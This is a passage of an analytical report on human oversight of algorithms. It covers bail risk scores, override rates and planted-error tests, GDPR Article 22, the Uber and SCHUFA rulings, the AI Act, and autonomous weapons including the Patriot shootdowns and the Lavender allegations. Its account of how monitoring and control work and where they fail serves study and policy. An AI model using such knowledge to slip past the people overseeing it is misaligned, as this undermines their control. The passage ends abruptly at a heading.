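Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The trial could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide would have been unlawful and impractical, so the estimate depends on the assumptions behind their simulations. The comparison between teams with and without the score is experimental and much more reliable.

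### Judges who override

Judges have been less successful. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version that took effect in 2011 classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A reform that year required judges to consider the assessment.

Research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because, Stevenson said, judges "were going back to their prior ways". A trial that ended after six months would not have detected this decline. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson complains that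 most writing on such tools discusses what should happen and that there is almost no evidence on what does happen.

The economist Alex Albright asked why the recommendations affected judges' decisions in Kentucky. The reform advised leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and Albright found that this advice made lenient bail about 50% more common, beyond the effect of the scores themselves. Her explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge suffers less for the mistake when the official advice was to release him. A judge may therefore follow a recommendation without finding it convincing, just as a duty officer may confirm a placement to avoid writing a report.

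According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier paper by Albright, judges in whiter Kentucky counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both uses of discretion widened the racial gap, whereas human discretion in Allegheny County seems to have reduced a racial disparity.

Some judges are much better at overriding algorithms than others. In another set of American bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and most of them did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events. This suggests that the region should ask which officers improve placements,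 not only whether officers do so on average. It could then give those officers more of the difficult cases or find out what they do differently.

Police officers have made the opposite mistake to these judges. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

### Why an override rate proves little

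The easiest way to check human oversight is to count how often people override the system. Critics often cite very low override rates as evidence that oversight exists in name only, as in Poland's former scheme for profiling unemployed people and in RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Green reports that some official guidance would treat decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

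A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that people defer to it. Two control rooms could each override 20 of 1,000 placements even if the officers in one found every error and the officers in the other changed placements at random.

| | Accurate system, careful officers | Poor system, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Placements changed | 20 | 20 |
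| Wrong placements corrected | 20 | 4 |
| Right placements made wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong placements at the end | 0 | 212 |

Both control rooms have an override rate of 2%, so the rate doesn't distinguish between them. A high rate is no more informative than a low one. A federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, in a system whose bail decisions were arbitrary in practice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also disagreed with the AI very often, but this didn't prevent discrimination. A target for overrides would be worse still, because officers could meet it by changing placements that don't matter.

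The region could learn more from seeded errors, which are mistakes it plants on purpose. It might mix 50 wrong recommendations for imaginary patients into an officer's normal work and count how many she rejects. Airport security services similarly project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If she caught 20, the best estimate of her detection rate would be 40%, but with so few tests the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The region would also need to include correct recommendations for imaginary patients, to see how often officers reject those. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or officers will learn to spot only the fakes.

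Having a second officer choose hospitals for a sample of patients, without seeing the system's recommendations, would show how much the recommendations influence officers. If officers disagree with the system in 15% of cases when they can't see its recommendation and 2% when they can, seeing it removes most of the disagreement. This doesn't show who is right, since the system may be persuading officers to drop bad choices.

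The override rate alone cannot show who is right, so the region has to compare outcomes. This is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient at the other hospital. Researchers instead compare groups of similar cases that different people happened to decide. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. The defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate. If the cases were otherwise alike, the stricter judges detained many people without measurably reducing crime.

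### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely. He argues that all 41 share two flaws.

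The first flaw in policies that require human oversight is that, according to most of the evidence, people cannot oversee algorithms as the policies expect. This leads to the second flaw. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and turns the staff who use it into a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame for its errors. When facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

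Green finds the same confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors, so it required judges to keep their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that a tool is useful only if it may sometimes change a sentence, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

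Some evidence suggests that human involvement reassures people. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought better of the decision-maker when a person worked with the algorithm than when the process was fully automated. The study measured only their impressions, so it does not show whether the person would catch errors. If Green is right that such a person often catches few errors, the participants' trust may be misplaced.

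He does not want to remove people and let the algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency should ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests have shown that the algorithm deserves trust:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
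|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the plan relies on people and the algorithm working together, the agency must also show that they can do so. It would start with quick experiments with members of the public, then run laboratory tests with its own staff, and keep monitoring after launch. It would publish its case, and an elected or otherwise accountable body would have to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

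Green's survey of the evidence acknowledged the Allegheny study as an exception, but it came before the trial by Grimon and Mills, who present their results as proof that human oversight can improve both efficiency and fairness. The teams in the trial had information that the algorithm lacked, time to talk and long experience, which fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found about people who are good at a task. Green was therefore probably right about many existing arrangements but too pessimistic about what oversight can achieve under good conditions.

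He also argues that even perfect oversight would be harmful where it makes an unjust system more respectable. This may be true of a system that nobody should use, but the outright bans he proposes already cover those. The argument is a poor reason to avoid better oversight of a system that places hospital patients, where catching more errors means fewer patients end up in the wrong ward.

A practical weakness of the proposal is that laboratory tests may mislead. The county would have learned little about experienced teams with access to family records by testing the child-protection tool on members of the public, and Kentucky's early results would have been too optimistic. An agency often cannot learn how its staff will use an algorithm until they use it on real cases. The approving body could therefore permit a limited randomised trial first, with an authorisation that lapses on a fixed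 date unless the results justify renewing it.

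## How law tests human involvement in decisions about people

Some of the policies in Green's survey require "meaningful" human involvement. European courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as meaningful, mostly in disputes over refused credit and drivers who lost access to an app. They mainly apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018.

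### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. To apply it to the hospital system, a lawyer would ask five questions:

1. Has the system made a decision about a person? Courts read "decision" broadly, and a score can be enough.
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? It does if no person plays a meaningful part in it.
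3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect her in a similarly significant way?
4. Does an exception apply? Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or she has explicitly consented.
5. Does she have the required safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

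Sending a woman with a broken hip forty kilometres from home probably affects her significantly. If nobody meaningfully reviews the placement, the region needs an exception under Article 22. It has no contract with her that depends on automation, and she is unlikely to be able to consent freely in an ambulance, so it would need a law that authorises the automated decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the minimum safeguards listed in the fifth question apply only to the contract and consent exceptions. Because the system also uses health data, Article 22 requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

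The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. This protects people who don't object because they don't know that a system is deciding about them.

If the duty officer properly reviews the placement before the ambulance leaves, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The patient then loses her right under that article to demand a human review afterwards, though she may have other ways to appeal, for example under administrative law. A region that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a strong reason to claim that its duty officer's review is meaningful.

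### A reviewer who can change the result

European data protection authorities agreed on a test for claims of human involvement in guidelines first adopted in 2017. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the guidelines' requirement that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information matters.

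Authority and competence cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They don't cover whether the reviewer has enough time, or whether her employer punishes her for disagreeing. The Dutch authority set out to fill these gaps with practical questions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it published the final version on 23 July 2025, with requirements for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and continued monitoring. The March draft groups its questions under four headings, which apply to the control room as follows:

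| Heading | Questions in the draft, shortened | What the region should check |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Can reviewers consider circumstances that the algorithm ignores? Could they decide without it? | Whether the officer can act on a crew's report about a patient |
| Technology and design | What do reviewers see, and in what order? Can they correct the data? | Whether her screen shows free beds at other hospitals |
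| Process | How much time do they have? Do they suffer for going against the algorithm? | Whether she can handle a placement every minute |
| Governance | Did anyone test the process with reviewers? Do their comments lead to changes? | Whether the software firm hears about repeated errors |

The draft's examples show how a reviewer can have formal authority and still be powerless. In one, a manager receives an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming. She sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to change the record. In Poland's scheme for profiling unemployed people, staff read in a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check. They rarely departed from the algorithm's result.

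Some of the suggested checks measure whether reviewers affect decisions. An organisation can ask them to decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, or plant misleading outputs to see whether they object. When an algorithm selects people for investigation, the organisation can also mix in people the algorithm did not select, so reviewers cannot assume every case is suspicious. The draft rightly treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

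Answering the questions does not prove that an organisation complies with the law, and the draft warns that the tool is not a checklist. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version, also leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly. Still, the regulator has used the tool in practice, citing it when it asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan to bring its automated risk selection into compliance.

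The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for them to assess themselves. It includes a maximum workload per shift, planted errors and measured reaction times. It also covers whether operators can halt the whole system without risking reprisals when they suspect a general fault. This would give the duty officer a power to suspend that Article 22 does not mention. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use.

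### The Uber and Ola judgments

The best-known test of a company's human review is a case brought by four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them, and nobody from the company had heard their side. Uber replied that a specialised team in Kraków investigated such flags. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and concluded that there had been meaningful human intervention. The team followed internal protocols, and two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

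On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

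The two courts disagreed about what Uber had to prove. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had some effect. The second approach is close to the counterfactual test, because it depends on whether the people in Kraków ever changed what happened to a driver, but the two aren't the same. A team could telephone every driver and still confirm every flag. The Kraków team may also have dismissed many false alarms before any driver heard of them, and Uber may have failed to show it. The region could avoid this problem of proof by recording the cases in which a duty officer's review changed a placement.

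The drivers who won this appeal had asked for information, and the court ordered Uber to give them the personal data behind the decisions. The ruling did not give them their jobs back. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, notes that the court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a stronger remedy from two years earlier, an order that gave Uber one week to restore several drivers' accounts. But Uber had not appeared in that case, so the court never tested the company's account of human review.

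The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day, one about Uber and one about Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers wanted information on several things, including a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company assigned rides. The court recognised several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, according to a report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

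These rulings matter for coordination because the court considered the combined effect of many assignments, each of which usually affects a driver very little. In a passage on Uber's pricing that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the court described "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that determine what drivers can earn. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by dividing its influence among thousands of small decisions. The same reasoning could help an ambulance crew if the hospital system kept assigning that crew the longest journeys.

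### An €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings. The finding is legally simpler than the 2023 judgment because the authority did not have to assess the quality of any human review.

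Uber disputes some of the facts. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also objects to the size of the fine, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 46% of the legal maximum, which depends on worldwide turnover. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing, so the amount may still change.

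Even if the fine stands, it will not compensate the drivers. The Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action for that. The regulator took about six years to decide the drivers' 2020 complaint, and by then Uber had already stopped the practice. The fine may deter other companies, but a driver who loses her income overnight needs a much faster remedy.

A person contesting a decision also needs help from others. A French human rights organisation brought the complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and a union and a data trust supported the British drivers. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) similarly found, in interviews about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals, that people's ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties as well as on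 rights they could use alone.

### When the score is already the decision

Uber controlled both the software and the people who reviewed its flags. But often one company calculates a score and another makes the final decision, which could let each blame the other.

In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

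The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that SCHUFA's production of a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch parliamentary document, summarises the ruling as meaning that Article 22 can apply when a decision depends mainly on the score, even if a person takes the final step. In the hospital system, the firm's ranking of hospitals might therefore be the decision if the duty officer nearly always follows it.

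The test is based on actual influence over the decision, which makes it better than a rule about who signs the form. But good reviewers could also fail it, since a careful bank employee will follow a very accurate score almost every time. The Court of Justice did not require evidence of what reviewers do when the score is wrong.

In its advice of October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority accepted that a public body may use an algorithm to select people for a check without a specific law authorising this, if the body has dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The selection is then only a reason to look more closely. If staff treat it as proof of fraud, the reasoning in SCHUFA applies again.

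People also need to understand a decision about them before they can contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be.

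In the hospital case, the region could tell the patient that the system would have chosen Hospital 3 if a nurse had been available for its last bed. She could then check whether one was. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must see it and weigh the patient's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

The Dutch authority has drafted guidelines on such explanations. Digital Policy Alert reports that organisations would have to give everyone a general explanation, typically in a privacy statement, and give a specific one to anyone who asks. They would also have to tell people about their right to human intervention. This information helps a person make her case, but someone with the power to change the decision still has to consider it.

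### The AI Act's duties to overseers

Unlike Article 22, which focuses on the person affected by a decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses on the person who oversees the system. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to essential services. The hospital system would probably qualify too, because the Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

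The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

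The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would serve the duty officer much better than a screen with one button. She would have the right to reject a placement and the means to stop the system if it began sending children to an adult ward.

The weakest duty is to make her aware of automation bias, since the bias can survive training. The duty to provide a stop button is also harder to meet than it looks, because stopping the software is safe only if the hospitals can place patients without it, and the supplier may know little about their backup plans.

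Article 14 mainly concerns what the overseer can do. A region could satisfy much of it on the day it installed the system, then give the officer so many placements that she never used her powers. However, regulators could interpret the word "effectively" to cover what happens in practice, and the organisation must monitor how the system operates. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will interpret these duties. According to The National Law Review, the EU's Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

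The patient gets much less from these provisions, because she cannot use the stop button and Article 14 does not give her a right to make the officer use it. Another article of the Act does entitle people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that harm them.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

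The platform must also ensure that its overseers have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and must protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This addresses the fear that the Polish handbook created. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that the system took or supported, and must receive written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. If she requests a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

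The right to review also avoids the odd result under Article 22, because it covers decisions that a system only supported. A worker therefore keeps this right even when a person genuinely took part in the original decision.

The directive does not specify how carefully a person must decide. A platform could ask an employee to approve 480 suspensions a day. Having to give written reasons for each one should make this harder, but software can write plausible reasons too. A court could take the Amsterdam appeal judges' approach and ask the platform for cases in which the employee refused to approve a suspension.

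National governments must write the directive into their own law by 2 December 2026. Until a country does so, its drivers and couriers generally have to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law in a claim against a private platform.

### California and the proposed changes to Article 22

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. A 2026 measure again targets firing decisions left to AI alone. Under any such rule, an employer can add a manager who approves whatever the software recommends, which is the problem the Amsterdam courts faced.

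The state's privacy regulations offer a possible answer. From January 2027, businesses will have to follow special rules when they use technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions, including many about employment. A business avoids these rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements closely resemble the European test and leave the same gap, since a person could meet all three and still never disagree with the output.

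The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may use solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. A lender could then more easily automate refusals that its staff could handle, although applicants would keep their right to human intervention afterwards. The separate Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22.

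### What the operator gets and what the decision subject gets

The rules differ in whom they help and in what an organisation has to show.

| Rule | For the person overseeing the system | For the person affected | What the rule tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence, if the organisation wants to rely on her review | A prohibition with exceptions, and in some cases a later human review | Real influence, if the court demands evidence |
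| AI Act Article 14 | Information, and the power to override or stop | Nothing directly | Mostly what the overseer is able to do |
| Platform Work Directive | Authority to override and protection from punishment | Reasons, review, and correction or compensation | Mostly procedure, backed by a duty to put mistakes right |
| California's privacy regulations | Authority to change the decision, if the business wants to avoid the special rules | A right to opt out of some decisions, or to appeal to a person who can overturn them | The reviewer's knowledge, work and authority |

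None of the texts expressly requires an organisation to show that human review changes wrong decisions. The Court of Appeal came closest in the Uber case, by reading a general provision strictly. Regulators could make this approach routine by asking for the results of tests with planted errors, which the Dutch tool and the EDPS checklist already recommend.

Timing limits all the rights that apply after a decision. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request, and the Platform Work Directive gives a platform two weeks. Either wait may be tolerable for someone refused a loan, but two weeks without income is hard for a driver. The woman with the broken hip would have left hospital before anyone replied. Only the duty officer can intervene in time, so Article 14 would probably help the patient more than any right of her own, provided the officer has the time and information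 to act.

These laws also give the people affected little power to end a system's authority altogether. A successful complaint under Article 22 can force a company to stop an unlawful practice, but the company may add a real reviewer and keep the software. The Platform Work Directive goes somewhat further by requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must take the necessary steps, including, where appropriate, discontinuing the system. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation, but the platform decides whether to switch the system off, unless a court or regulator orders it to.

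## Human control over autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Human control over weapons therefore depends on international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight wars, and on each country's policy. An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its users will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A commander who launches one is in much the same position as the region's board, which sets rules for the hospital system but never sees the placements.

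### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy in 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. In April the group replied that this promise meant little unless the government explained what kind of control it meant, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In November it told diplomats that an operator needs enough information about the target and its surroundings, that a person must actively start the attack, and that someone must be accountable for the result. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed that year to hold a first meeting on the subject.

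In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre took the phrase to require three things:

1. The people who use a weapon make informed and conscious decisions about using it.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that they are acting lawfully.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its users, so that people can control its use effectively.

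None of this requires a person to approve each strike. Horowitz and Scharre argued that any standard should start from how people use existing weapons. The crew of a Second World War bomber often had little idea what their bombs would hit, and someone who fires a homing missile cannot always call it back. A rule requiring perfect knowledge of the target would therefore forbid many ordinary weapons. The warning is fair, but past practice is a poor guide to what should be acceptable now. For example, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions bans bombing a city as if all the separate military targets in it were one.

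The United States uses a different standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained to the UN expert group in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon and mission, and that judgment about using force is different from manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise that judgment before launch. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use.

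The "meaningful" and "appropriate" standards would often permit the same weapon. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles far from any civilian could satisfy both. But "meaningful" implies a minimum of human control for every weapon, while "appropriate" could allow very little human judgment when the Pentagon decides the situation calls for it. Both words are vague, so the practical measures behind them matter more than the wording.

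### What a commander can settle in advance

The UN expert group tried to set out such measures in its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). The draft combines the two standards in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states "should" ensure this through several measures, but nothing in it was final until the group had agreed on everything.

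Suppose that a commander launches a drone to find and destroy tanks, and that nobody will approve its strikes. The measures would work as follows:

| Measure | What it controls | What it leaves to the drone |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command | Who assesses whether the mission is lawful, and who answers for it | Every decision after launch |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | How much harm the drone can do, and how far conditions can change while it flies | Which vehicles it attacks within the limits |
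| No significant change to the mission parameters without a person | Whether the limits stay as the commander set them | Small changes, and choices within the limits |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the drone destroys or disables itself | When the mission ends | Anything it does before then |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Whether it flies among civilians, and whether it hunts people | Telling a tank from a lorry |

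The chain of command matters most for tracing a strike to a responsible person, and does not improve a drone's ability to recognise tanks.

The limits on the operation reduce harm even when the drone makes mistakes. Suppose 20 civilian lorries cross the area each hour and the drone mistakes one in 50 for a tank. In five hours it would encounter 100 lorries and attack two on average. Cutting the mission to one hour would lower the average to 0.4. The commander could also limit the drone to one engagement, so that it could attack at most one lorry. If engineers had badly underestimated the error rate, the drone might make several mistaken attacks within an hour, but the engagement limit would still restrict it to one. The time limit, however, also keeps the commander's information current, since a road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees by the afternoon.

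Limits on a drone would be worthless if it could rewrite them, so the draft covers changes made through machine learning during the mission. But it does not define a "significant" change. If the drone learned that tanks are often camouflaged with branches, it might start to attack lorries carrying firewood, even though its written instructions had not changed.

The clause on deactivation comes closest to revocability. It covers weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" weapons that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A drone with a two-hour timer and no radio could therefore comply, even though its commander could not call it back if she saw refugees after ten minutes. A radio command would let her recall it, but the enemy may jam the signal. It makes sense to have both, with the timer as a backup. Neither would stop a missile that the drone had already fired.

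States have written much more precise rules of this kind for mines. The convention's protocol on mines, amended in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The draft on autonomous weapons has no comparable figures, so "timely" could mean seconds or weeks.

The limit to "military objects" could also be important. Read literally, it would keep autonomous weapons from targeting soldiers, because soldiers are not objects. But the limit is only something states "should" observe, and the draft does not ban targeting people.

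### Two Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crew approves each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone intervenes.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had no link to the wider picture of the airspace.

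On 2 April, another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) recounts that an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing an American pilot in an F/A-18.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado but lacked the information to know it was wrong. In the F/A-18 case, people took the step that led to the shot without realising what it would do. A rule requiring human approval would have added a safeguard only in the F/A-18 case, and the Tornado case shows that such approval can do little to prevent a mistaken shot.

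Most of the draft's measures would not have helped much either. The Patriots already stayed in known places under a clear chain of command, and people could switch them off. Their target types were also restricted, but that helps only if the machine recognises the types correctly. Realistic testing, which the draft covers elsewhere, would have been more useful. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that crews had learned to trust the software and that the system was largely automatic. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

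With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms in addition to the nine real missiles, so almost a third of all alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had trained against large missile attacks would expect nearly every alarm to be real.

### When a person approves the machine's advice

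A system that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides whether to attack. The best-known dispute about such a system concerns Gaza.

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said they did this even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

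The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. According to the military, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law.

The main disagreement between these accounts is whether anyone independently checked the targets. A short final approval does not show that no one did, because an analyst may already have spent hours on the case. But if the officers are right, oversight was nominal, with lethal results. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 people as targets in an hour. With an error rate of 10%, about 18 of these approvals would be mistakes, and confirming that the target is a man would catch few of them. Experiments on automation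 bias give little reason to expect officers to notice the rest.

To find out who is right, an investigator would need records of how often analysts rejected the system's suggestions and what evidence they looked at. Such records are rarely public in wartime. Anews, a Turkish news site, notes more generally that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

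A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to Lavender under either account. The December draft defines such a weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator's intervention in these tasks, but in Gaza a person approved the target and aircrews or other soldiers carried out the strike. The draft's call to reduce automation bias also applies only to autonomous weapons. A state could therefore obey every rule on autonomous weapons and still kill people on a machine's recommendation after a 20-second check. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles far out at sea may be under much better control, even though nobody approves its shots.

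### What states agreed in September 2026

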